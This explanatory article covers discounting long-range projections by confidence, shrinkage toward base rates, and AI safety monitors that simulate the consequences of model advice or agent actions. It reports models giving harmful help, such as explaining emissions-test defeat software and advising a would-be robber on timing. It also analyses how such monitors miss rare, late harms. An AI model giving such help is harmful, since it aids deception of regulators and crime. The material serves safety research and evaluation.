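# Discounting long-range projections by confidence, and how far estimates of distant risk can be trusted

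## What a confidence discount does to a projection

A projection is an account of what will follow from a situation or an action, step by step or year by year. A weather service projects next season's temperatures, a finance ministry projects the costs and benefits of a railway, and researchers may use a computer model to project the effects of a new law over a century. A projection's horizon is how far ahead it runs. Its later parts usually deserve less trust than its earlier ones, because errors build up and more can happen in the meantime. Many forecasters and planners therefore give later outcomes less weight.

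Suppose a simulation of a proposed policy shows a small harm in each of the first ten years and a large harm in year 60, and its builders are fairly sure of the early result but much less sure of the late one. A common way to decide how much the late harm should count is to apply a confidence discount, which multiplies each projected outcome by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor expresses how much trust an outcome at that distance deserves, so it falls as the distance grows. Whether this is the right calculation depends on why the factor falls, and it is usually the wrong one when the only reason is distrust of a projected risk.

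### The exponential form and a sixty-year example

Most confidence discounts shrink the factor by the same proportion every year:

c(t) = g^t = e^(−kt)

Here t is the number of years ahead, g is the share of the weight that remains after each year, and k = −ln g is the same rate of decline in continuous form. The weight falls by half in 13.5 years when g = 0.95 and in 69 years when g = 0.99.

The weights 1, g, g², … sum to 1/(1−g). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of years that count, which is 20 years at g = 0.95 and 100 years at g = 0.99. The weights from year H onwards sum to g^H/(1−g), so their share of the total is g^H. The years from 60 onwards therefore hold 4.6% of the weight at g = 0.95 and 54.7% at g = 0.99. The name "effective horizon" can mislead, since more than a third of the weight lies beyond it in both cases.

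Now suppose the policy does 1 unit of harm a year in years 1 to 10, and 100 units in year 60. With a yearly factor of 0.95, the early harms count as 0.95, 0.9025 and so on down to 0.5987, for a total of 7.6. The factor for year 60 is 0.95^60, or 0.046, so the late harm counts as 4.6.

| Weighting | Early harm (years 1–10) | Late harm (year 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 a year | 9.5 | 54.7 |
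| 0.95 a year | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Cut-off at year 50 | 10 | 0 |

The ranking of the two harms flips at about 0.959, so an analyst who picks 0.96 will call the late harm the bigger problem, while picking 0.95 would make it the smaller. It is hard to imagine evidence about a sixty-year simulation that could justify choosing one of those numbers over the other.

A cut-off gives no weight to outcomes after a set date, while even a steep discount gives them some. At 0.95 a year, raising the late harm from 100 units to 166 would be enough to put it back at the top. With a cut-off at year 50, a harm in year 60 makes no difference, however large it is.

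### Three reasons that share one formula

One reason to give later outcomes less weight is time preference, which means valuing an outcome less because it comes later, however certain it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the economists' version to Koopmans, who in 1960 derived exponential discounting from assumptions about preferences. He assumed that choices depend on the delay between rewards, not on calendar dates, and that an earlier reward is preferred to an equal later one. These assumptions imply a single constant discount factor between zero and one.

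A quite different reason is that the people affected, or the plan itself, may no longer exist. The weight is then a probability of survival. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning Over Multiple Horizons*, set out the derivation, which they take from earlier work by Sozou. Let s(t) be the probability of surviving to time t. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted so far, and in symbols it is h(t) = −(d/dt) ln s(t). If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, solving this equation gives s(t) = e^(−λt). That is the exponential discount again, with g = e^(−λ), and g now means the probability of getting through one more period. (An uncertain hazard rate gives a slower decline.)

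Another reason to discount is distrust of the projection. The people will exist and their welfare matters as much as anyone's, but the model may be wrong about what happens to them.

Nobody can tell from the discount factor alone which of these reasons produced it. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) gives preference axioms and a constant hazard rate as alternative grounds for the same exponential function. Fedus and colleagues show that every course of action has the same value in a world with the hazard and no discount as in a world with the matching discount and no hazard. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, the factor may not express a belief. Designers often treat it as a setting to tune, because a factor below one keeps endless sums finite and makes the learning procedure converge.

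Official practice also mixes the reasons for discounting. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets out how British officials should compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. Its standard rate of 3.5% a year is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk, and 2% for the expectation that people will be richer and so gain less from an extra pound. The rate drops to 3% after year 30, so a benefit in year 60 is multiplied by 0.1468. For effects on health and life, the Treasury leaves out the wealth component because it considers an extra year of life worth no less to richer people, and this raises the multiplier for year 60 to 0.4361.

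On the Treasury's factors, the late harm in the example counts 14.7 if it is a loss of money and 43.6 if it is a loss of health. The early harms count 8.3 and 9.2 respectively. The late harm therefore outweighs the early harms in both cases, though the margin depends heavily on the kind of harm. None of the discount rate's components measures how reliable the appraisal's figure for year 60 is. The catastrophic-risk component allows for disruptions that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project.

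The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* objects to this kind of bundling, using deaths from escaped radiation as its main example. At a discount rate of 5% a year, Parfit writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The ratio is nearer 300 million, but the objection still holds.) Parfit accepts that there could be good reason to worry less about the later deaths if a remedy will probably exist by then, since they would be far less likely. But a discount for time turns this claim about probability into a claim that the deaths would matter less if they happened, which almost nobody believes.

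Parfit also objects that predictions do not become less reliable at a steady n percent a year, as the exponential formula implies, and that many become more reliable with distance. We can be more confident that a particular wooden bridge will have collapsed by year 300 than by year 3. The same is true of any harm with a small, constant chance of striking. At 1% a year, it has a 10% chance of having struck by year 10 and a 45% chance by year 60. A discount for falling reliability would reduce the second figure far more than the first, although both are calculated from the same 1% estimate.

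The Treasury's guidance partly separates the components. For projects that run beyond 50 years, officials must repeat the calculation without pure time preference, which raises the year-60 factor from 0.1468 to 0.1923. The difference between the results shows how much impatience contributes. In an independent review of the guidance, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend dropping that test and using the discount rate to account only for how far away an outcome is in time and how much its value moves with the fortunes of society. They argue that everything else belongs in the estimates of costs and benefits. By that rule, doubts about whether a simulation is right should change the projected harm before anyone applies a discount rate to it.

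### Low confidence leads back to the base rate

How those doubts should change the estimate depends on what happens in the cases the discount factor leaves out. If the year-60 factor of 0.046 is a survival probability, nobody is left to suffer the harm in the other 95.4% of cases, so the harm there is zero and multiplying by 0.046 gives the correct average. If 0.046 instead expresses trust in the simulation, the simulation is a poor guide in the other 95.4% of cases, but people are still there and could still be harmed. The best available estimate for those cases is the base rate, meaning how often harms of this kind happen when nothing more specific is known.

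Moving an untrusted estimate towards the base rate has the name shrinkage. For a projected risk p, a base rate b and a confidence factor c:

estimate = c × p + (1 − c) × b

Suppose the simulation puts the risk of a serious harm in year 60 at 30%, the base rate is 10%, and the confidence is 0.046. Multiplying the projected risk by the confidence gives 0.046 × 30%, or 1.4%. Shrinking it toward the base rate gives 1.4% plus 0.954 × 10%, or 10.9%. When confidence is below 1, the two formulas agree only if the base rate is zero.

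An analyst who had never seen the simulation would put the risk at 10%. One who has seen it, and who partly believes its warning of a raised risk, reports 1.4%, about a seventh as much. The discounted probabilities also fail to add up to 100%. If the risk of harm is 30%, the chance of no harm is 70%, and multiplying that by the same 0.046 gives 3.2%. Harm and no harm then have a combined probability of 4.6%, although one of them must occur. Shrinkage keeps the total at 100%, and it can also raise an estimate. If the same distrusted simulation had projected a risk of 2%, shrinkage would have returned 9.6%.

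Kahneman and Tversky (1973) state in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that the less accurate specific evidence is expected to be, the less weight it should get and the closer the prediction should be to the prior. They also found that people don't follow this rule. In one experiment, students read five short personality sketches and ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely each person was to be in them. The experimenters told one group that such predictions are right about 55% of the time, and another group that they are right about 27% of the time. The second group reported less confidence in their first choices (56% on average, against 70%), but their rankings were hardly closer to the estimated sizes of the fields, which were the prior information here. The average correlation was 0.16, against 0.13 in the first group.

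Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the position of someone holding a useless sixty-year simulation. Subjects estimated the probability that a man drawn from a group of 100 was an engineer. Some heard that the group held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, others the reverse. With no description of the man, they answered 30% or 70%. With a description written to carry no information about his profession, the median answer was 50% in both conditions. Given a worthless description, subjects ignored the base rate they had used correctly without one.

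Insurers have a method for avoiding this. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, sets a customer's expected loss at Z times the customer's own record plus (1 − Z) times the average for the group. In the chapter's main model, Z = n/(n + K), where n is the number of observations and K is the typical variance within one customer's record divided by the variance between customers' true averages. The customer's own record therefore gets less weight when records are noisy and more when customers' true averages differ widely.

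In one of the chapter's set-ups, claims arrive at random and customers' true averages are spread evenly between 0 and 2 claims a year. K is then 3, so one year's record gets a weight of a quarter. A customer with two claims in that year has an expected rate of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1, or 1.25 claims a year. Multiplying the two claims by 0.25 without adding the weighted average would give 0.5, and the insurer would charge a customer with twice the average number of claims half the average premium.

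Seasonal weather forecasters follow the same rule. The Climate Prediction Center's *Seasonal Outlook*, a set of maps from the US National Weather Service, sorts thirty years of past seasons into a warm third, a cold third and a middle third. Where the forecasters have no tool that favours either extreme, they give each third a 33.33% chance and label the region "equal chances". *Understanding NOAA’s monthly and seasonal climate outlooks* explains that even when the signal is strong, they give the opposite extreme at least a 3.3% chance. If they multiplied each probability by their confidence instead, a region with no signal would get a zero chance of a hot, cold or normal summer.

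*On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) uses information theory to define the forecastability of a quantity at a given horizon. Forecastability is the quantity's ordinary entropy, a measure of uncertainty, minus the entropy that remains once the forecaster has used the available data. This difference is also the most by which any method can beat the long-run distribution of outcomes, if forecasts are scored by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. When the data carry almost no information about a distant date, the best possible forecast is therefore close to the long-run distribution rather than to zero.

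The decline need not be smooth either. Catt describes a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, in which the data are informative 1 to 4 months ahead and again 11 to 13 months ahead, but not in between. An exponential confidence factor would give the forecast for month 8 more weight than the one for month 12, which is backwards. Catt's measure is also a poor guide to rare disasters. An event with a chance of one in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.008 (using natural logarithms), so even perfect foresight of it would barely raise the measure.

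A weakness of shrinkage is that somebody has to supply the base rate. The actuary has thousands of customers and sees outcomes every year, and the Climate Prediction Center has thirty years of seasons, but there may be no comparable record for a policy's effects in year 60. At low confidence, nearly all of the estimate comes from the base rate, which contributes 9.5 of the 10.9 percentage points in the example. With a base rate of 1% instead of 10%, the answer would be 2.3%. The argument is then about which past cases resemble this one, which is at least a question about the world, rather than how far to trust the simulation. Multiplying the projection by the confidence level avoids that question only by implicitly setting the base rate to zero.

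Zero is sometimes the right default for a policy's effect. Suppose the simulation gives a 30% risk with the policy and 10% without it, and the base rate is 10% in both cases. Shrinkage yields 10.9% and 10%, so the policy adds 0.9 points, which is 0.046 times the projected 20. When the sensible default is no effect, multiplying the projected effect by the confidence weight is the same as shrinking it. But that default needs evidence. Suppose instead that one in ten policies of this kind has led to such a harm, and that the risk without the policy is 2% in both the simulation and past experience. The shrunken estimates are then 10.9% and 2%, so the policy adds about 9 points even though almost nobody trusts the simulation.

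### Discounting harms, benefits or both

A projection of harm usually comes with a projection of benefit, and a confidence discount can apply to either. HM Treasury has officials multiply both costs and benefits by the discount factor for the year in which they occur. A common factor cannot change which side is larger within a single year. If year 60 brings a benefit of 80 units and a harm of 100, multiplying by 0.95 for each year reduces them to 3.7 and 4.6. The harm is still larger, but the difference has shrunk from 20 units to 0.9, so almost any near-term item will outweigh it.

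Discounting only the harm changes the result to a benefit of 80 against a harm of 4.6, which makes a strong case for going ahead. An analyst can do this unintentionally, for example by taking the benefits in a business plan at face value but marking down the harms as speculative because they come from a simulation. Discounting only the benefits would block projects just as arbitrarily. If the business plan and the simulation both extend sixty years ahead, both need a confidence factor, and any difference between the factors should reflect a known difference in accuracy.

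Even a common factor favors policies whose benefits come early and harms come late. If the early harm in the sixty-year example becomes a benefit of 1 unit a year for ten years, and the harm of 100 in year 60 stays, the policy loses 90 units without a discount. It loses 45.2 at a factor of 0.99, but at 0.95 it gains 3.0 and passes the appraisal. The discount also counts against prevention, because the cost falls today at full weight while, at 0.95, a harm averted in year 60 counts at 4.6% of its size.

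Uncertainty is not always a reason to give the future less weight. Freeman and Groom recommend a standard rate of 3% for the first 30 years, but 1.5% for what they call social insurance projects, such as pandemic preparation. These projects pay off most when society is doing badly, and a benefit is worth more in a disaster than in good times. Under their proposed rates, preventing 100 units of harm in year 60 would count as about 20 units for an ordinary project and about 47 for social insurance. To let officials discuss fairness separately, they also recommend listing the undiscounted net benefits of projects affecting later generations year by year, which would show the year-60 benefit as 100.

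## Language models that simulate the consequences of their own advice

Projecting the effects of a policy over sixty years used to take a team of specialists, but a language model will now produce such a projection on request. People also ask these models for advice on health, money and public policy. In most safety training, a person or another model reads only the answer and judges whether it seems harmful. This method misses advice that looks harmless but does damage later.

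*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible remedy, a system that projects what would happen if somebody followed a model's advice. The model then revises the advice in light of those consequences. The system has no discount rate, but its rules for ending the search and selecting events limit how far ahead it projects and tend to drop harms that are rare, severe and late.

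### From first answer to revised answer

The process begins with a user's question and a model's first answer. An event model, which can be the same language model, lists events that could follow if the user acted on the answer. It then lists events that those events could cause, and continues level by level. This breadth-first search covers near-term consequences before distant ones and produces a graph in which arrows run from cause to effect and one event can have several causes.

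The event model gives each event a short description, such as increased public concern about jobs lost to AI, and three labels:

- likelihood (low, medium or high) "given the trajectory", meaning the chain of earlier events
- timing (immediate, short-term or long-term), for effects that appear within days, months or years
- severity (low, medium or high).

The search stops at a maximum depth, or earlier if the event model rates every event on the newest level as unlikely. The program then ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. Neither step uses the timing label.

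For each remaining event, a language model names groups the event would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. The event model then describes how the event would affect these groups and what would worry them. The original model uses these descriptions and a summary of the most critical events to write a new answer, and the cycle can repeat. Sun and colleagues also used revised answers as training data, so that a model could learn to give more careful advice without running a simulation each time.

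### What the tests measured

To test the system on indirect harm, Sun and colleagues assembled 100 prompts that contain nothing openly dangerous but could lead to harm if somebody acted on the model's answer. The prompts cover settings such as schools, workplaces and relationships. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and human annotators checked them. The system improved on the alternatives by more than 20% at recognizing the harmful prompts.

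However, the correct answers came from a similar process. A language model drafted possible long-term consequences for each prompt, and the annotators judged whether the reasoning led to a harm that was plausible by common sense. A high score therefore means that the system agrees with another model and a human reader about which harms are plausible, but it doesn't show whether those harms would happen.

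Sun and colleagues also took 100 random prompts from each of three existing safety benchmarks. The first answers came from an "uncensored" version of Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini projected the events. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each revised answer with one from a rival method and chose the better one or declared a tie. In a second round, GPT-4o-mini both gave the advice and projected the events. The table shows the results against multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers.

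| Model giving the advice | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 92% won, 2% lost | 76% won, 14% lost | 54% won, 25% lost |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% won, 0% lost | 61% won, 18% lost | 50% won, 39% lost |

The advantage on SafeRLHF shrank with the better-trained model. Sun and colleagues suggest that this model already covered much of the knowledge needed to predict consequences, so the projection added less. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than either, so projection may help them less.

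These win rates are weak evidence of foresight. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, so a model can do well on it by refusing, without looking ahead. None of the rival methods gave the model a list of wrong or irrelevant consequences, so it is unclear whether the projected events need to be realistic or whether any warning would make the model more careful. A good projection also does not guarantee a good answer. In one case, a user who planned to rob a convenience store asked how long to keep a cousin waiting in the car. The projected consequences were reasonable, but the revised answer urged the user to reconsider and then recommended the shortest possible wait.

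The only comparison with real events covers one case. Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt in the voice of the head of an engineering team whose cars meet emission standards only under controlled conditions. The team is considering software that detects an official test and adjusts the engine for it, as Volkswagen's did before the scandal of 2015. The model's first answer explained how to build the software. The model's projection of the consequences included an investigation by regulators and a public outcry, and its revised answer advised strongly against the plan.

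Sun and colleagues left out the year and all names so that the model could not use what it knew about the scandal. But the description fits the scandal so closely that a model trained on news reports could recognize it anyway. And because the scandal did happen, the test doesn't measure how often the system predicts scandals that never happen.

Nobody tested whether the events the system places years ahead come true. Sun and colleagues sorted the errors they found in projected sequences, and 71.6% were causal inconsistencies, 16.2% logical, 5.4% temporal and 1.4% factual. These are shares of the errors, so they can't be used to work out how many of the projected events were wrong. Causal mistakes matter more in a longer chain because every later event depends on the links before it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not model uncertainty along the chain, and that precise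 probabilities for each step would be hard to obtain.

### A horizon limit without a discount rate

The maximum depth is a cut-off measured in causal steps rather than years, and one step can take a day or a decade. With a limit of five steps, the system could include a lawsuit twenty years away that takes two steps to reach, but not a harm next year that takes six.

The rule about unlikely events is harder to interpret, because "likelihood given the trajectory" has two meanings. It could be the chance of an event if everything before it in the chain has happened. If this is 80% at every step, the event model would rate the tenth event as highly likely, although the chance that all ten happen is only 0.8^10, or about 11%. Distant events would get too much trust, and only the depth limit would end the search.

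The label could also mean the probability of the whole chain up to that event. With the same 80% at each step, that probability falls to 64% after two steps, 33% after five and 17% after eight. Multiplying the step probabilities therefore produces an exponential discount with g = 0.8 per step, without anyone choosing a discount rate. If "unlikely" means below 20%, the search ends at the eighth step.

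On either reading, the probability of a single chain is a poor measure of a distant danger, because many chains can lead to the same harm. If fifty mutually exclusive chains each have a 1% chance and all end in the collapse of a bank, the collapse has a 50% chance, even though each chain looks unlikely enough to drop. Parfit's wooden bridge is an extreme case, because it will almost certainly collapse eventually, although no particular way of collapsing is probable. The system's graph allows one event to have several causes, but the process never adds up their probabilities.

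Ranking projected events by likelihood and severity can also remove distant risks. Suppose a city asks whether it can save money by inspecting an old dam less often. The projected events include critical press coverage (high likelihood, medium severity), the loss of a few inspectors' jobs (high likelihood, low severity) and a dam failure in twenty years that kills 500 people (low likelihood, high severity). If the program scores each label from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores, the press coverage gets 6 and the other two events get 3 each, so the dam failure ranks level with the loss of a few jobs. At a 2% chance of failure, the expected loss is ten lives, but the scores don't reflect that. A deadlier failure would not rank higher, because this one already has the top severity label. If the dam failure is dropped from the list, it gets no weight, just like a harm projected after a cut-off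 date.

Sun and colleagues also tried another search order, in which the program follows one chain until it reaches an unlikely event, then restarts from the most likely event so far. The win rates were similar. Because the number of events grows exponentially with depth (with four consequences per event, the tenth level alone would hold about a million), they suggest cutting off unlikely branches early to save computing time. This would make deeper searches practical, but the program would discard rare branches before simulating their later consequences, which could be severe. Ranking by severity first, and reporting likelihood next to it, would keep the dam failure on the list, but someone would have to read through more far-fetched disasters.

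### Stated likelihood as a confidence factor

The event model gives each event a likelihood, which should not serve as the confidence factor because low likelihood is different from low confidence. The model may rate an event as unlikely because such events rarely happen, or because its training text contains little about them. In the second case, the sensible estimate is the base rate, and dropping the event treats missing knowledge as evidence of safety.

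Language models are also poor at stating how sure they are. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes a study by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of 5. Multiplying projections by a confidence that rarely drops below 0.8 would discount a forecast for the 2080s little more than one for next month. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) attributes the problem to models having learned how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right. It adds that even informative self-assessments get worse when the questions differ from those the model has seen before, as questions about the distant future usually do.

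The problem remains when models use words instead of numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models turn eleven probability expressions into percentages. On average the models put "possible" at about 51%, against about 37% for people in earlier studies. Most models also gave "unlikely" a higher number than people do, by amounts that varied from model to model. Two event models could therefore assign the same probability to an event but label it differently, and so end the search at different depths.

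Chains of events are also difficult because they require joint probabilities. Even if A and B are each probable, it may not be probable that both will happen, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that the joint probability falls with each event added. Models can break such rules confidently. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a well-known puzzle that asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more probable. Jev answered the original puzzle correctly all 500 times, but answered an edited version incorrectly all 500 times, with an average confidence of 94% to 95%.

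A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for anyone who accepts the stated odds. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that models' forecasts about stocks became less coherent when the questions included joint events linking different days or different stocks, and a projection over many years consists almost entirely of such links.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and treats the stated score as one noisy observation. Under the insurers' credibility formula, the score would get more weight the better past scores had matched what happened. Researchers can collect those outcomes quickly for events a few days ahead, but for events decades ahead the model would be long out of use before the outcomes were known.

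### Other treatments of distance and uncertainty

Several systems from 2026 handle distance in time differently, though over much shorter spans. In these systems, "long-term" means later in the same computer task or conversation.

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids long chains of predictions. Its system, SafePred, checks the actions of AI agents that operate a computer. Such an agent might change the computer's main version of Python to get one project running, and so break other services that depend on the old version. For each proposed action, a language model makes two predictions from the current state. One describes what the screen will show next. The other skips the intermediate steps and describes the effect on the task as a whole, including whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can undo.

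Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this. Predictions drift away from reality over several steps, and an attack or a change in the environment can come at any point. Their caution is consistent with a proof that shorter planning is better when a model is inaccurate, and with measurements showing that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer.

The system then lists the safety rules that the predicted consequences would break and converts the list into a risk score. The score does not discount violations that come later. But it also does not include a probability, so a remote possibility can count as much as a near certainty once the model has predicted it.

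Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, do use an explicit discount. Their system gives each proposed action one score for immediate hazard and another for risk that is building up. To train the second score, they took recorded runs that led to a hazard and labeled the steps before it. For a step that comes d steps before the hazard, the label is:

y = e^(−(d−1)/1.5) for d = 1, 2 or 3, and y = 0 for any earlier step

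The labels are therefore 1, 0.51 and 0.26, then zero, which amounts to a confidence discount with a cut-off. A step four steps before a disaster gets the same label as a step in a run where nothing goes wrong. Lin and colleagues chose the horizon and the rate of decay by trying a few values and comparing the resulting warnings, without measuring how fast predictions become unreliable.

At run time, the system averages the build-up score over recent steps, so weak signs that persist can still trigger an alarm. On a benchmark in which risk accumulates gradually, it intervened before the hazard in 96.3% of dangerous runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. Some of those warnings must have come at steps where the training label would have been zero. On the same benchmark, Lin and colleagues found that SafePred raised an alarm in 37.0% of dangerous runs and 44.4% of safe ones, although they were testing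 a competitor to their own system.

*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how the other parties in a negotiation or discussion will respond to something an agent might say. The model sorts the possible responses into a few clusters, each with a probability, an example reply and average outcomes. Some of these outcomes apply right after the response and others at the end of the conversation. A residual category covers all remaining responses and has a combined probability and average outcomes, but no description.

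The model values an action by multiplying each category's average outcome by its probability and adding the results, including the residual. In one example, asking $90 gives a seller a 60% chance of a sale and an expected $54, while asking $80 gives a 90% chance and an expected $72. A system that considered only the most likely response would predict a sale at either price and ask $90.

The residual serves the same purpose as the base rate in the shrinkage formula. Suppose the described responses have 70% of the probability and an average loss of 10, while the residual has the other 30% and an average loss of 40. The expected loss is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40, or 19. Leaving out the residual would give 7, which assumes zero loss in the cases the model does not describe.

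The residual offers limited protection because the training figures come from 50 simulated continuations of each action. A response with a 1% chance of occurring will be missing from all 50 about 60% of the time. The residual therefore covers responses that appeared too rarely to get their own cluster, but not those that never appeared. Pham and colleagues also leave open whether the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and they tested the model only on conversations between language models.

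### Success in simulation and failure in reality

A projection can be entirely consistent internally and still be wrong from an early step onwards. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, measured how serious this problem can be. An AI agent attempted each task twice, once in a real text-based game and once with a language model simulating the game's responses. The games were ALFWorld and SciWorld, which is set in a science laboratory. The researchers then replayed the actions from the simulated run in the real game. They compared an ordinary prompted model with their own system, Trace2Env.

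| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success on replay in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

With the prompted model, the agent succeeded in 97% of its simulated ALFWorld runs, but only 3% of its action sequences worked in the real game. In one run, for example, the agent tried to place a box of tissues with the command "put", which the real game does not support. The simulator responded as if the box were in place, and all its later responses were consistent with that, so the agent finished the task in a state the real game had never reached.

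Internal consistency does not show how much confidence a language model's projection deserves. The model writes each step to fit the steps before it, so after one false step, the later steps will be consistent with the error. The lack of a contradiction is therefore no evidence that the projection is true, although a contradiction would prove that something in it is wrong. A long, detailed chain may seem more convincing than a short one, even though it has had more chances to go wrong.

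Trace2Env did better because it extracts rules and examples from records of past play. It also keeps a separate account of what is currently true in the game and checks each change before accepting it. The agent succeeded less often in this simulation, but far more of its successes were real. Long and colleagues could establish this only by going back to the real game. Nobody can check a sixty-year projection for a society this way, because its history can't be replayed.

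A simulator can also err consistently in one direction. *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated sixty days in the lives of ten people. In trial runs, the model tended to select favorable outcomes even when its instructions mentioned setbacks, and long projects finished unrealistically fast. The researchers therefore had the model write several possible outcomes, from good to bad, and had the program pick one at random. When they removed the random choice, the share of actions that did not go as intended fell from 49% to 19%.

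Neither figure comes from observing real people, and the study's scores measure coherence within the simulation. If the same preference affects projections of the consequences of advice, though, those projections will leave out harms they should include. A confidence factor cannot correct this, because it can only shrink harms that a projection already includes.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) directly compares models with human behavior at different distances. In one experiment, four players decide in each of ten rounds how much to pay into a common pot. Eight of eleven models made first-round payments close to those of human players, but none matched human payments by the end of the game. In another experiment, swapping the order of two options changed one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.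 The models tested were open models that run on a single consumer graphics card, and stronger ones may do better.

Bin Tareaf concludes that simulated societies can currently support only exploratory claims. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that they should not inform consequential decisions without clear limits on how people build, validate and use them. Validation is the hardest of these conditions to meet for a projection of year 60, because researchers have measured the loss of accuracy over only ten rounds of a laboratory game.

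## Planning with an inaccurate learned model

In reinforcement learning, researchers can have a program plan with a flawed model and then measure how well the plan works in the environment the model imitates. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether discounting distant outcomes corrects for a bad model. Discounting raises average results when data are scarce, but it can also remove a large late loss from the calculation, even when the model is perfectly accurate.

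The program, or agent, is always in one of several states. It chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, without knowing in advance where its actions lead. It learns a world model from a limited record of past steps. This model predicts which state will follow a given state and action. If an action led from one state to another in 3 of 5 recorded cases, the model gives that move a probability of 60%. The agent then treats the model as exactly right and works out the best policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Researchers score this policy in the real environment, which in most studies is a computer simulation.

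### One factor for scoring, another for planning

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separated two discount factors that designers often treat as one. The evaluation factor γ_eval is part of the task and determines the score. The planning factor γ is a setting inside the planner and can be lower. The planning loss is the gap between the score of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy, both measured in the real environment with γ_eval, at the starting state where the gap is largest.

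Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

Here R is the largest possible reward in one step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of recorded samples of each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ, depending on where the actions lead.

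The first term bounds the loss from ignoring late rewards. With R = 1, it equals the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ). If researchers evaluate the agent with γ_eval = 0.99 and it plans with γ = 0.9, this is 100 − 10 = 90. The highest possible return is 100, so the bound allows a loss of nine tenths of it even with a perfect model. Planning with γ = 0.98 would still allow a loss of 50.

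The second term is the loss from model error, and it grows as the planning factor rises. An error in a transition probability can shift the estimated value of what comes next by up to 1/(1 − γ), and such errors can recur over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the expression is squared. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the part in front of the square root by 100.

N also grows with γ. At γ = 0 the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal (unless there are ties). At higher values of γ, many more policies can be optimal, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one looks excellent because of a fluke in the data. This is overfitting, and a lower planning factor reduces it by leaving fewer candidates.

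If H is the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) and ε is the square root, the bound for R = 1 and γ_eval = 0.99 becomes 100 − H + 2H²ε. If ε did not depend on H, the bound would be smallest at H = 1/(4ε). Since ε is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data would halve ε and double the best horizon. The right discount factor for a projection therefore depends on how much data went into the model.

### Experiments with small and large data sets

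Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. In each state, an action could lead to any of five randomly chosen states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The agent learned its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded runs of ten random steps. The researchers then had it plan with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and scored every resulting plan with a discount factor of 0.99.

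The loss was usually U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate planning factor. On average, the best factor rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps in a task whose own effective horizon is 100. More data also went with a higher best factor in almost every individual environment.

A second experiment used an accurate model that was too large to search completely. The task was RockSample, in which a robot on a grid collects rocks of unknown quality. The planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible continuations before each move, and Jiang and colleagues varied how many steps ahead it looked. The planner always earned the most at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

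Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) later reproduced the main result in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, finding the same U-shape and the same rise with more data in environments drawn the same way. They also plotted the bound, which favors planning at the full 0.99 only above about 900,000 samples per transition. With the data in the experiments, at most 25 samples on average for each action in each state, it would favor a factor of zero. The bound gets the direction of the effect right, but it shouldn't be used to choose a specific discount factor.

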